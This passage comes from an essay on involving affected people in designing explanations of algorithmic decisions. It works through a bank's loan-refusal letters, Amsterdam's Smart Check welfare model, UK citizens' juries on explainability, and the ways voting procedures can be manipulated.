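| Tenants' group | "Does this rule penalise renters?" | Average points and approval rates for renters and owners, and the repayment evidence for the rule | Every year | A public report in the main languages of the group's members | A complaint about the rule, which the bank must answer in writing |
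| Auditor | "Do the letters match the model?" | The inputs, model version, comparison group and letter for a sample of cases | On request, and after every update | A data file | The power to have wrong letters reissued |

Each requirement is specific enough for someone to check. A requirement to "be transparent about late payments" would be too vague, because the bank could claim that almost any letter met it.

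Some of these requests conflict. The loan officer wants a short explanation on screen, while the applicant wants every late payment listed. The auditor needs the bank to keep records that applicants might want it to delete. The tenants' group wants figures for renters, which the bank can't produce unless it asks applicants whether they rent. Giving the officer and the applicant separate documents solves the first problem, but the other two require a decision about privacy.

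### 5. Build rough prototypes

The bank can now draft some letters about an invented applicant, on paper, before anyone programs anything. UTOPIA's crude mock-ups are a good precedent. A rough draft is easy to throw away, and people may be more willing to say the whole idea is wrong if nobody has spent months on it.

*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) presents three versions of an explanation for one approved loan, all about credit enquiries, the checks that lenders make on an applicant. The first gives the number of enquiries that would have led to a refusal. The second adds that applying for new loans could have increased the number, and the third refers more vaguely to activities that require an enquiry. All three concern the same fact, but they differ in how clearly they indicate what to avoid.

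Researchers have also collected wording from the public. For *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), paid online workers supplied 2,432 responses, which yielded 60 different reasons for refusing a loan. The researchers then rewrote the explanations to express sympathy, among other things. Refused applicants might have preferred a phone number, so the bank's panel should decide what to add to the explanations.

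If all three drafts compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, the panel can choose a tone but not the comparison group. At least one draft should therefore answer a different question from the others. An engineer should also check that the bank can produce each letter accurately, so that the panel does not choose one the bank can't provide.

### 6. Test them on real tasks

Participants should use the drafts to do what a refused applicant would have to do. In one task, a participant could receive an invented bank statement showing a payment made on time and a refusal letter listing it as late. She would have to find the mistake and work out whom to contact. Another task could use a correct refusal to check that the letter does not lead everyone to appeal. A loan officer could also take a practice call about each draft from someone who has received it.

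New volunteers from the groups identified in step 2 should do at least some of the testing. By this stage panel members know the scoring formula and the history of every sentence, so a letter that is clear to them may confuse a newcomer. A dozen testers can reveal where a letter misleads people, but they can't reliably show which of two fairly good letters leads to more justified appeals.

Time often limits what participants can do in a workshop. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes workshops with Kiva, an online lending platform, that used realistic scenarios about search results and personalised emails. Kiva's leaders preferred two one-hour sessions, and each had to fit in an introduction, a design activity and a discussion of how to assess fairness. In an hour, an applicant could react to a draft letter but would struggle to also check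 it against her records and write an appeal.

### What participants can settle, and what engineers have to find out

Participants can decide what the letter is for, which reasons are acceptable, how to word them and how to judge success. Loan applicants might say they care more about finding errors than about getting advice, or that "years at address" is unacceptable as a reason unless the bank shows why it matters. Participants can't settle by vote whether a letter matches the model, whether a table reveals someone's private data or how long an explanation takes to compute. But the answers to these two kinds of question depend on each other.

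Fidelity is the best example of this. Suppose the bank writes in its letter that it refused our applicant because of a late payment. This could mean that she would have passed without the late payment, which is true. It could also mean that one late payment is enough for a refusal, which is false because the average applicant also has one and still passes. An engineer can test either claim, but first has to know which one the bank means.

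Shanklin and colleagues find this problem throughout research on fidelity. Any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The tests reflect different choices about what an explanation claims, which comparisons to use to check it and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose should guide these choices, which gives participants a role in a matter that seems purely technical.

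Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed choosing the reasons in refusal letters by ranking them by their Shapley values. For example, an applicant's risk score might rise by 4 because she has both a short credit history and heavy use of her existing credit, though neither would matter alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. But correcting a mistake in her credit use alone would cut the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

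A panel that cared most about errors might therefore ask the bank to rank each factor by what would happen if it alone changed. The engineer would then have to point out that this rule fails in a different case, when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing only one would change nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. The panel might respond by asking for every record that counted against her, whatever its rank, a solution that neither side would be likely to reach without the other.

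Privacy can work the same way. The tenants' group might want the gap between renters and owners for every neighbourhood. If only three renters in one neighbourhood applied, an average could reveal too much about them, so the engineer might propose a minimum of 20. The panel could then combine neighbourhoods or several years of data, depending on what it wanted to find out.

**Computing limits** affect how soon applicants can get an explanation. Dhar and colleagues note that methods such as LIME often run a model hundreds of times for one explanation. If the bank used an outside company's model that took two seconds to respond, 500 runs in a row would take about 17 minutes. The panel might decide that applicants should get their payment records immediately and the rest of the explanation the next day.

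### 7. Decide by an agreed rule

The panel now has the test results, the engineers' findings and probably some disagreements. Mushkani and colleagues mention consensus, voting and a community veto as ways to settle disagreements, along with a charter that sets out everyone's role. The bank and the panel should agree on a decision rule at the start, because anyone who already knows the test results can favour the rule that produces the answer they want.

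Suppose the panel has six refused applicants, two members of the tenants' group, two loan officers and two managers, and that adopting a letter takes eight of the 12 votes. The auditor advises but does not vote, because she must later check the result. The applicants and the tenants' group could then adopt a letter that everyone from the bank opposed. On Arnstein's ladder this would be delegated power only if the vote binds the bank. If the bank's directors can overrule the panel, it is placation, however many seats the applicants have.

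The directors are responsible for obeying the law, so they must be able to reject an unlawful letter. The charter could allow rejection only on that ground and require written reasons within 30 days. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how a community veto would work alongside an organisation's own lines of accountability, so a bank that tried this would have little to guide it.

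A majority can also harm a minority. If only one member uses a screen reader, the other 11 might vote for a letter built around a chart. The charter should therefore protect each applicant's right to a letter she can read, just as it protects her right to see her own records.

### 8. Publish what was adopted or refused

The bank should publish every request with the decision, the reason for it and who made it. For example:

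| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show each late payment in full | Adopted | Testers found more errors |
| Name the comparison group | Adopted | The panel chose applicants who only just passed |
| Publish the exact points for each factor | Refused by the directors | Risk of gaming; the auditor can see them |
| Stop counting years at address | Postponed | The bank will publish repayment evidence within six months |

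The refusals are the most useful part because they let outsiders judge how much power the panel had. If a bank published only the requests it adopted, a panel that lost every important argument could still look influential. In the example, the directors refused one request on grounds other than legality, so readers who compared the table with the charter would see that the bank had broken its own rule.

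*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) uses public records like these for an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. To qualify, a project needs a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, so user testing alone does not count. If a bank published only photographs of a workshop, readers would have no evidence that the participants had any influence. The bank should still leave out participants' names unless they agree, since few people want strangers to know they were refused a loan.

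### 9. Review after deployment

Retraining a model can make its explanations wrong. Suppose the bank retrains its model and each year at an address now counts for two points instead of one. Our applicant scores 8 − 3 + 4 = 9, so she needs only $5,000 more income or one more year at her address. If the software that generates the letters still uses the old formula, her letter will say she needs $15,000 more income or three more years.

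The panel and the bank should therefore agree in advance on what triggers a review. One trigger should be a new version of the model. Others could be a fall in fidelity for renters or a rise in successful appeals. Dhar and colleagues recommend logging when and how people use explanations, documenting each method's assumptions, and giving users a way to report misleading explanations. Their example concerns clinicians, but the bank could offer the same to applicants.

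Mushkani and colleagues also ask who pays for audits and how the project keeps its knowledge when people leave. A panel may dissolve once the letters are finished, leaving only the bank's staff to remember why the panel chose a particular comparison group. A standing committee could keep some of the original members and replace the others in stages. Their proposal also lets such a committee recommend suspending or shutting down a system, so applicants who accepted the model in step 1 could reconsider after seeing what it did.

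## What have projects that involved stakeholders found?

Amsterdam already had a standing committee that could recommend stopping a system. In March 2022 the committee told the city to abandon Smart Check, a welfare model that had not yet screened any live applications, but the city went ahead with it.

### A welfare council that advised against the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening and reduce needless investigations.

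The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. Much like the lending formula, it adds up a contribution from each input. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and the final version used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file.

The committee, called the Participation Council, had up to 15 members, some of them benefit recipients and others representatives of interest groups. According to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the Smart Check team gave the council a detailed presentation in late 2021 on the model's purpose, its data and the tests for bias. After two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It thought treating year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate because only about 3% of applications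 were fraudulent. It also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control.

The presentation helped the council contest the model. Members could object to year of birth only because the city had told them about it, and the city then removed age and other inputs that might lead to discrimination. The other two objections were about whether the city should have such a model at all, and no explanation of the model could have answered them. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

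Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be true, but the council's objection about proportion was reasoned. Officials saw the needless investigations as a reason to choose cases better, while the council thought there was too little fraud to justify scoring every applicant.

### The choice the city made itself

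The first large test, in May 2022, showed that the model was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality, although nationality was not one of its inputs. How biased it looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Out of every 100 applicants | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
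|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| Non-Dutch | 53 | 18 | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but when the model flagged an applicant, it was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That reason is sensible, but the choice is about values, and people who had been investigated could have helped to make it. They would not have needed the technical vocabulary, which can confuse people. Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization*, cite a study in which lay people struggled with explanations of fairness because of terms such as "false negatives".

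The city adjusted the weights of cases in the training data, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. It then ran a live pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. The city says on its project page that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its account is easier to check.

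### Did the council stop Smart Check?

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had just recommended stopping, and the elected city council later agreed with the decision. The city says on its project page that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in developing the model, which is fair as far as the inputs are concerned. But the Participation Council had raised the same worry about discrimination in 2022, and the city kept going for 20 months after that council told it to stop. Only a pilot on real applicants persuaded the city. It estimates that the whole project cost about €535,000.

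This was consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder. Elected politicians did not have much more influence. The Pulitzer Center investigation quotes city councillor Elisabeth IJmker, who learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start and felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The city has stopped the model and gone back to relying on its caseworkers, so the problem the model was supposed to solve remains. While developing Smart Check, the city had tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Van der Vliet says the Participation Council had always called the old process discriminatory. If the city had taken the council's advice in March 2022, it might never have measured that bias, but it could have studied its caseworkers without building a model.

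Smart Check's explanations were mainly for city staff, not applicants. In the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city says that the model shows which data led to a flag, and that staff would be trained to use this information. The entry does not mention an explanation for the person flagged. Last changed in September 2025, it lists the model as "out of use" but still includes better accuracy and more equal treatment among its advantages. A resident who reads the entry will therefore see the claims the city made before the pilot, but not the results that led the city to stop.

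The city abolished the Participation Council soon afterwards. The formal decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) rests on a proposal dated 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Smart Check ended. The timing may be a coincidence, but the rules for a later advisory council bar former members from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so the people who had learned to question a risk model cannot bring that experience to the next one.

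The council's opposition may not have been unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. Offering them a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected the technology. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems, though its results suggest that many of them would oppose building the systems at all.

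### When citizens would give up an explanation

The results of two citizens' juries in the UK suggest that the public does not always want explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how 36 people, 18 in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, spent five days in February 2019 considering whether AI systems should provide explanations even if this makes them less accurate. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity and education, and paid each £500 plus £25 for expenses.

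The jurors first heard from four experts, one of whom argued for accuracy and another for explanations. They then discussed four imaginary uses of AI. In each, an organisation could choose from three systems:

- **System A** was 75% accurate, and its reasoning could always be traced from start to finish.
- **System B** was 85% accurate and showed which facts mattered, but not how they mattered.
- **System C** was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

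The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system and how many said it was very or fairly important for the person affected to get an explanation.

| Decision | A | B | C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

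In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a transplant patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they did not think there was one best person for a job, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. They debated the criminal justice case most passionately. Some doubted that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. Jurors also thought an explanation could help an offender and the police discuss the decision.

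In the kidney case, thirteen jurors said an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three gave up any accuracy for one. At least ten jurors therefore valued an explanation and still chose the system without one, and they might well have taken both if they could. The medical votes do not show that jurors thought explanations were worthless.

In the criminal justice vote, choosing system A over system C meant accepting 250 mistakes in every 1,000 cases instead of 50. If nobody caught any of system C's mistakes, system A's explanations would have to help people catch 200 of its 250 to leave the same number uncorrected. The entrance-exam experiment gives little reason to expect that, because people accepted many wrong answers whatever explanation they saw. The 15 jurors who chose system A could reply that they also wanted offenders to learn something, and that an unexplained decision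 can be unfair even when it is accurate.

### How much the vote depended on the question

The juries' organisers knew that the trade-off was partly artificial, but they kept it because they wanted jurors to face a clear choice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was one of the bodies that commissioned the juries. The ICO's *Project explAIn* interim report (2019) acknowledges that some experts call the trade-off a false dichotomy, and that presenting it this way may have led jurors to put too much weight on accuracy.

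Rudin would object most strongly to the criminal justice case. Her short list of rules for predicting rearrest suggests that the police might not have had to give up any accuracy for a full explanation, so the jurors were asked about a trade-off that a real police force might never face.

People also answer differently when explanations don't seem to require giving up accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 doctors in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked the doctors to give up accuracy for it. Another survey, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable and had them set the balance with a slider. Its title matches the juries' medical votes, but the juries also worked from the premise that more accurate AI is often less explainable.

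Two other features of the juries may have widened the gap between jurors' views on medical and other decisions. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. In the other two cases, the witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, so jurors did not hear from a rejected applicant or an offender. The questions also encouraged jurors to think about the majority who would get a correct decision. Some industry representatives later wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

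The recruitment result is the least secure, because the ICO's conclusion would have depended on the city if it had held only one jury. Both juries saw the same materials and could question the same witnesses, but Manchester's votes split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B.

The jurors were also not decision subjects in the usual sense. The organisers wanted a cross-section of the public and excluded people with a special interest in the topic. This selection suits a question about public policy, where everyone will bear the consequences of mistakes and might one day have a stroke. It is less suitable for finding out what refused applicants need, because most jurors had to imagine those needs.

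### From the juries to official guidance

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, used the juries to prepare guidance for organisations. They also held three discussions in March 2019 with data scientists, executives, and lawyers and compliance staff. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from the private sector. Some executives said that companies blamed technical difficulties when they failed to explain decisions, but that the real obstacle was more likely to be cost.

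The resulting guidance, the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, came out in May 2020. One of its central ideas, set out in *What are the contextual factors?*, is that organisations should fit an explanation to the field they work in, the decision's impact, the kind of data, how urgent the decision is, and the audience. The ICO says it identified these five factors from its research, "particularly with members of the public".

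The juries had limited influence on the guidance. The organisers had asked jurors when and why explanations mattered, but not what they should contain, what form they should take or when people should receive them. Officials and researchers had to decide these points themselves. They decided, for example, that someone who forgoes an explanation of the model's reasoning may still want to know how safe the model is. The guidance therefore suggests telling patients what a diagnosis means for them and how reliable the system is. This interpretation of the medical votes is more careful than "patients do not need explanations", but nobody had asked the jurors about it.

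In one place the guidance goes further than the jurors' reasoning supports. Some jurors said that a medical explanation would be of limited use because patients could not change the facts behind it. The guidance adds that people are less likely to disagree with an output based on biological data. But a patient who cannot change her genes can still suspect that the laboratory mixed up two samples, just as our loan applicant can dispute her late payment.

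The guidance would serve our applicant better. For decisions based on social data, it recommends telling people what data the organisation used and where the data came from, which would prompt her to check the payment record. But she could not insist that the organisation follow the guidance, which the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after a new data law came into force in 2025.

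The ICO checked how the guidance was working, mainly by asking deployers. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, reports that the ICO consulted 56 organisations that used AI to make decisions about customers. They liked the guidance and found it readable but long, and some parts were of little use to small firms. The ICO responded by publishing a summary. Hackston reports no feedback from people who had received the explanations, so the review does not show whether customers understood more or challenged more errors.

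### What employment advisers designed

In one Estonian project, people outside the development team designed explanations themselves. The country's unemployment service uses a random forest model called OTT to predict, from 60 facts about each jobseeker, whether that person will find work within 180 days. For *Explaining It Your Way*, Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024) invited five of the service's advisers to a one-day workshop and paid them €400 each. Five researchers helped to run the workshop.

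The advisers described a typical working day, listed what went wrong with OTT, and then worked in two groups to redesign its screen on paper. Both groups chose the same problem, that they did not know how to interpret what OTT showed them. One adviser said she would not use a prediction in a meeting unless she could give her client the reasons for it.

Both groups also chose text over charts, because their software was already full of charts, they could read text faster, and they could copy it into a client's action plan. They wanted the text to appear only when they clicked on a factor, with a suggestion for what the client should do next. A jobseeker reading about herself at home might have quite different preferences from an adviser who sees six to eight clients a day.

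The workshop shows why someone also has to check whether an explanation is true. One of the advisers' sample texts said that a client who lived in the countryside without a driving licence would find it harder to get a job because fewer workplaces were within reach. This is plausible, but OTT finds patterns in past records, which do not establish why a licence matters. People with licences may differ in other ways, such as having more money. An adviser who told her client to get a licence would be relying on a causal claim that the model had not tested. Weitz and colleagues planned to ask OTT's developers whether the explanations were feasible, but they did not test the paper designs in real meetings.

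The advisers found it hard to say what they wanted. One knew what she wanted to see but struggled to give an example, and another said they used OTT every day without analysing how to improve it. The researchers had to suggest topics, such as trust and fairness, to get the discussion going. This helped, but it meant the discussion partly followed the researchers' categories.

The advisers were not very worried about fairness, because they trusted OTT's developers and could ignore its predictions. Jobseekers might have seen this differently, since an adviser's freedom to ignore a prediction does not protect a client whose adviser believes it. Weitz and colleagues note that systems of this kind are more likely to misclassify members of minorities, such as foreigners, as at high risk of long-term unemployment. They recommend including clients in future projects.

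The workshop also changed the advisers. One said she now understood better how OTT supported her and would probably use it more. Weitz and colleagues treat this as a benefit, and greater understanding surely is one. But neither the screen nor the model had changed yet. A deployer could therefore make users more willing to use a system by running a workshop, without ever building what they asked for.

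### When a prototype looks like the facts

Another weakness of paper designs emerged during a three-year project at a natural history institution. Benjamin and colleagues spent more than a year and a half of the project on workshops, interviews and paper prototypes with staff. They concluded that staff needed a system that used machine learning to group research projects by theme, so that people in different departments could find collaborators.

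The researchers reported that when they showed staff the first working version, the staff treated the groups as fact rather than as suggestions, and read the picture in ways that confirmed what they already believed about the institution. This was a serious failure, even though the staff had not misunderstood anything technical, because the system was meant to help people see past the existing departments.

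Early participation helped to choose the system but did not reveal how people would read its output. Paper sketches contain invented results, which nobody is tempted to believe. Once the prototype showed real colleagues and projects, it looked like a map of the institution. Benjamin and colleagues then held a workshop where staff worked with possible explanations of the system, to study how the staff reached their interpretations. A bank that follows the steps in the previous section should therefore keep the paper drafts, but also watch what people conclude from letters that contain their own data.

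### How far participation reached

The four projects gave people very different kinds of influence.

| Project | Who took part | What they could decide | What changed | What was tried in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK citizens' juries | 36 members of the public | Which imaginary system to recommend | Advice on when different explanations matter | The guidance, as judged by 56 organisations |
| Smart Check | A council of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates | What to advise the city | The model's inputs | The model, on nearly 1,600 applications |
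| OTT | Five employment advisers | The content and layout of paper designs | Wording and layout, on paper only | Nothing |
| Natural history institution | Members of staff | What to tell the researchers they needed | The type of system, then the researchers' approach to explaining it | A working prototype, shown to staff |

Participation had its most direct effect in Estonia, where it changed wording and layout. Participants there had the most freedom, and the organisation had not promised to build anything. In the UK, participation affected general advice about which explanations to give. Neither the jurors nor the Participation Council nor the Estonian advisers chose the technical method for producing the explanations. Amsterdam had picked a readable model for its own reasons, and the Estonian advisers worked with the random forest they already had.

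Only the Participation Council tried to decide whether a real organisation should use a model, and the city overruled it. The city accepted the council's objection to using age as an input, which was in line with its own wish to avoid another discrimination scandal. Interest convergence would predict this, but one case cannot rule out the simpler explanation that removing an input is much easier than cancelling a project.

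None of these projects compared a participatory design with a conventional one. Smart Check's pilot tested the model, but there was no second version built without the council's advice, so nobody can tell whether removing age made it fairer. Weitz and colleagues came closest to addressing the question when they considered an approach that would take less effort, in which researchers would work from a standard list of the questions people ask about AI. They thought it could have produced some of the same findings, but believe the workshop was worth the extra effort because it revealed how strongly the advisers identified with their clients and how little attention they could spare during meetings. They may be right, but they did not try the other approach, so they could not show that the advisers' screen would have been worse without the advisers' input.

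## Can participation itself favour some groups?

The five employment advisers in Estonia designed explanations that suited advisers. Nobody had invited the jobseekers whom the explanations described. Participation gives influence to those who take part, and they may have little more in common with the people the decisions are about than the engineers did.

### What most projects let people decide

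Delgado and colleagues collected 80 papers whose authors had used participatory techniques to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors. They recorded what participants could influence, who chose the participants and how often they took part.

| Finding | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
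| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |

Delgado and colleagues count explanations as part of the interface, the part of a system on which project teams most readily ask for opinions. This would be convenient for the bank, which could let applicants choose the wording and layout of a refusal letter while refusing to discuss the lending rule, which determines most of what a truthful letter can say.

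Some projects also used stand-ins for the people affected. Teachers stood in for children, and trained actors for patients. One interviewee recruited colleagues at a technology company who shared a background with the intended users, but admitted that such employees might be "strange in different ways". Loan officers would be the obvious stand-ins for the bank's refused applicants, but they hear only from those who phone.

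In other projects, the stand-in was a model that participants had trained to vote on their behalf. One interviewee, who was building a system to allocate resources, found that many participants' priorities changed during the training. At first they thought about their own access to the resources, but they came to care about poverty and income too. People's views can change again after the training ends, and the model would keep voting according to their old views.

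Newer evidence from companies is no more encouraging. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58% had involved typical users of their system. But 32% said the system affected people who did not use it, and only 11% had involved any such people. Refused applicants belong to this group, since the bank's staff use the scoring model. Most of the sample came from a paid-survey website, so the percentages are rough. Kallina and colleagues also read guidance from 29 organisations, 26 of which expected participation to rebalance decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for involving stakeholders.

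Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects gives a more hopeful picture. Participants helped to formulate the problem in 85 of them and took part in governance in 72. But the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, while Delgado and colleagues included any design project that used participatory techniques, so both pictures could be accurate. In both, people seldom take part in building the model itself. The atlas records participation in training for only 16 projects and in model development for nine.

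### How the organisers' choices and other people's advantages add up

Organisers have much discretion, even when they mean well. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same research, reports that project owners usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each person played and whether the group had to reach a consensus. Companies often settle a system's objectives before they involve anyone outside the project. None of the practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had worked out those objectives with the system's users or the other people it affected. One described being under pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

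Confident people and organised groups have an advantage before the first meeting. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said that some participants "just kind of came" to the team and asked to work with it. A refused applicant with two jobs is unlikely to do that. The researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues looked for organisations with enough staff and time to collaborate. One of them found it useful to approach a charity's director of advocacy, because having such a post suggested that the charity had capacity to spare. This approach would favour a tenants' union with a paid director over seasonal workers with no organisation. These interviews show who gets to take part, but neither study measured who talks most once the meetings begin.

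Participation also takes time, and Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this burden can fall on people who are already marginalised and may not want to donate their labour. Three of the five researchers in Kim and colleagues' study said that their non-profit partners were no longer using the algorithms built for them, though some partners had gained funding or better data during the projects. Volunteers who gave their time to an abandoned system may gain nothing from it, even though researchers can still publish a paper about it.

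Consultation can also lend credibility to a decision already made. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since 2016 to score families when someone phones its child-welfare hotline. The county spent four years on the process, which included an external ethical review, and describes it as a model of responsible governance. According to the paper, the county had settled the main question by the time it bought the system, and professionals spoke in place of the affected families. The county's evaluations measured accuracy and disparities between groups, but could not address the objection to the tool's premise, which was that the county should not treat signs of poverty as signs of risk.

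This argument relies on official documents, and people may have said things in meetings that the documents omit. If so, the public still cannot find out from the record how the county answered them. The county's process had some value, because an outside review can make a tool more accurate and fairer between groups, but it was poor evidence that affected families accepted the tool.

### How the order of votes can decide the winner

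Even with a well-chosen panel, whoever runs the meeting can sometimes determine the result. Suppose nine refused applicants must choose one kind of explanation for the bank's letter. Option A is advice on what the applicant should change, B is a ranked list of reasons, and C is a comparison of how the rule treats different groups.

| Panel members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
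| Three who want to reapply soon | A | B | C |
| Three who suspect a mistake in their records | B | C | A |
| Three renters who think the rule is unfair | C | A | B |

Six of the nine prefer A to B. Six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. So whichever option the panel adopts, two-thirds of its members would rather have had a particular one of the others. This is known as the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends entirely on the order:

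| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first vote always wins. A bank manager might want A because advice attracts fewer complaints than a comparison between groups. The manager could get A just by suggesting that the group vote between B and C first, even if everyone votes freely and the votes are counted honestly.

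Panel members could resist if they knew one another's rankings. The three who suspect a mistake would see that if B won the first vote, it would then lose to A, their last choice. By voting for C in that first vote, they could get their second choice instead. But strangers at a meeting will find this harder to arrange than members of a group that has talked beforehand. And a manager who expected such tactics could put C against A first. The renters would then see that C, if it won, would lose to B, their last choice, so they would vote for A, which would go on to beat B.

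A scoring system doesn't solve the problem. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, all three options tie on nine. Adding a tenth applicant who wants to reapply soon makes A win, with 11 points to B's 10 and C's 9. Whoever controls the invitations can then determine the result as effectively as whoever controls the agenda.

The easiest way to manipulate the vote is to leave C off the ballot. A then beats B by six votes to three, and the bank can announce that two-thirds of applicants chose practical advice without mentioning that two-thirds would have preferred C to A. Delgado and colleagues note that in projects based on social choice theory (the mathematics of combining people's preferences), technical experts often choose the options before anyone ranks them.

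The example depends on an unusual pattern of disagreement. If five of the nine had put the same option first, it would have won whatever the order of votes. No published project seems to have reported a cycle like this among people choosing explanations. But removing an option or choosing who takes part can change a result without a cycle, and the evidence on who sets the terms of participation suggests that both are easy to do.

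### Ways to limit control over the agenda

Unlike most things people vote on, explanations can be given together, so an applicant can receive more than one. The bank could put the advice and the ranked reasons in the letter and publish the group comparison once a year, since it is the same for everybody. Then no group would have to go without the explanation it preferred. The letter would be longer, though, and if readers stop after the first page, somebody still has to decide what goes on that page.

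Another remedy is to guarantee minorities something before voting starts. If any third of the panel could insist on one item, each of the three groups would get its first choice. This rule protects only groups large enough to use it, so the panel's charter would still have to protect individuals. The rule would also protect the bank if the bank held a third of the seats.

An independent chair could decide the order of votes by lot. That would stop the manager from choosing the winner, but the winner would then depend on chance. The chair would do better to tell the panel that no option beats both of the others and ask whether its members could combine some of the options.

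A chair could also make sure that the bank reports disagreement honestly. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes studies in which Montréal residents judged pictures of streets. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria but left real differences, which Mushkani thinks cities should record. In one workshop, residents compared images from two versions of a model, one of which Mushkani had adjusted to fit local people's preferences. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. An organiser could truthfully report either that 70% of the judgements expressing a preference favoured the adjusted version or that only a third of all judgements did.

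### When the company keeps the final decision

None of these rules would help if the bank could dissolve the panel after a vote it disliked. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that participation of this kind leaves the developer's power intact. They compare it to life under a benevolent dictator, whose subjects may be treated well but have no guarantee that this will continue. Political philosophers call this dependence on someone else's will domination, and it is a wrong even if the powerful party never abuses its position. On this view, a bank that adopts every one of its panel's suggestions still dominates its applicants if it was free to ignore those suggestions.

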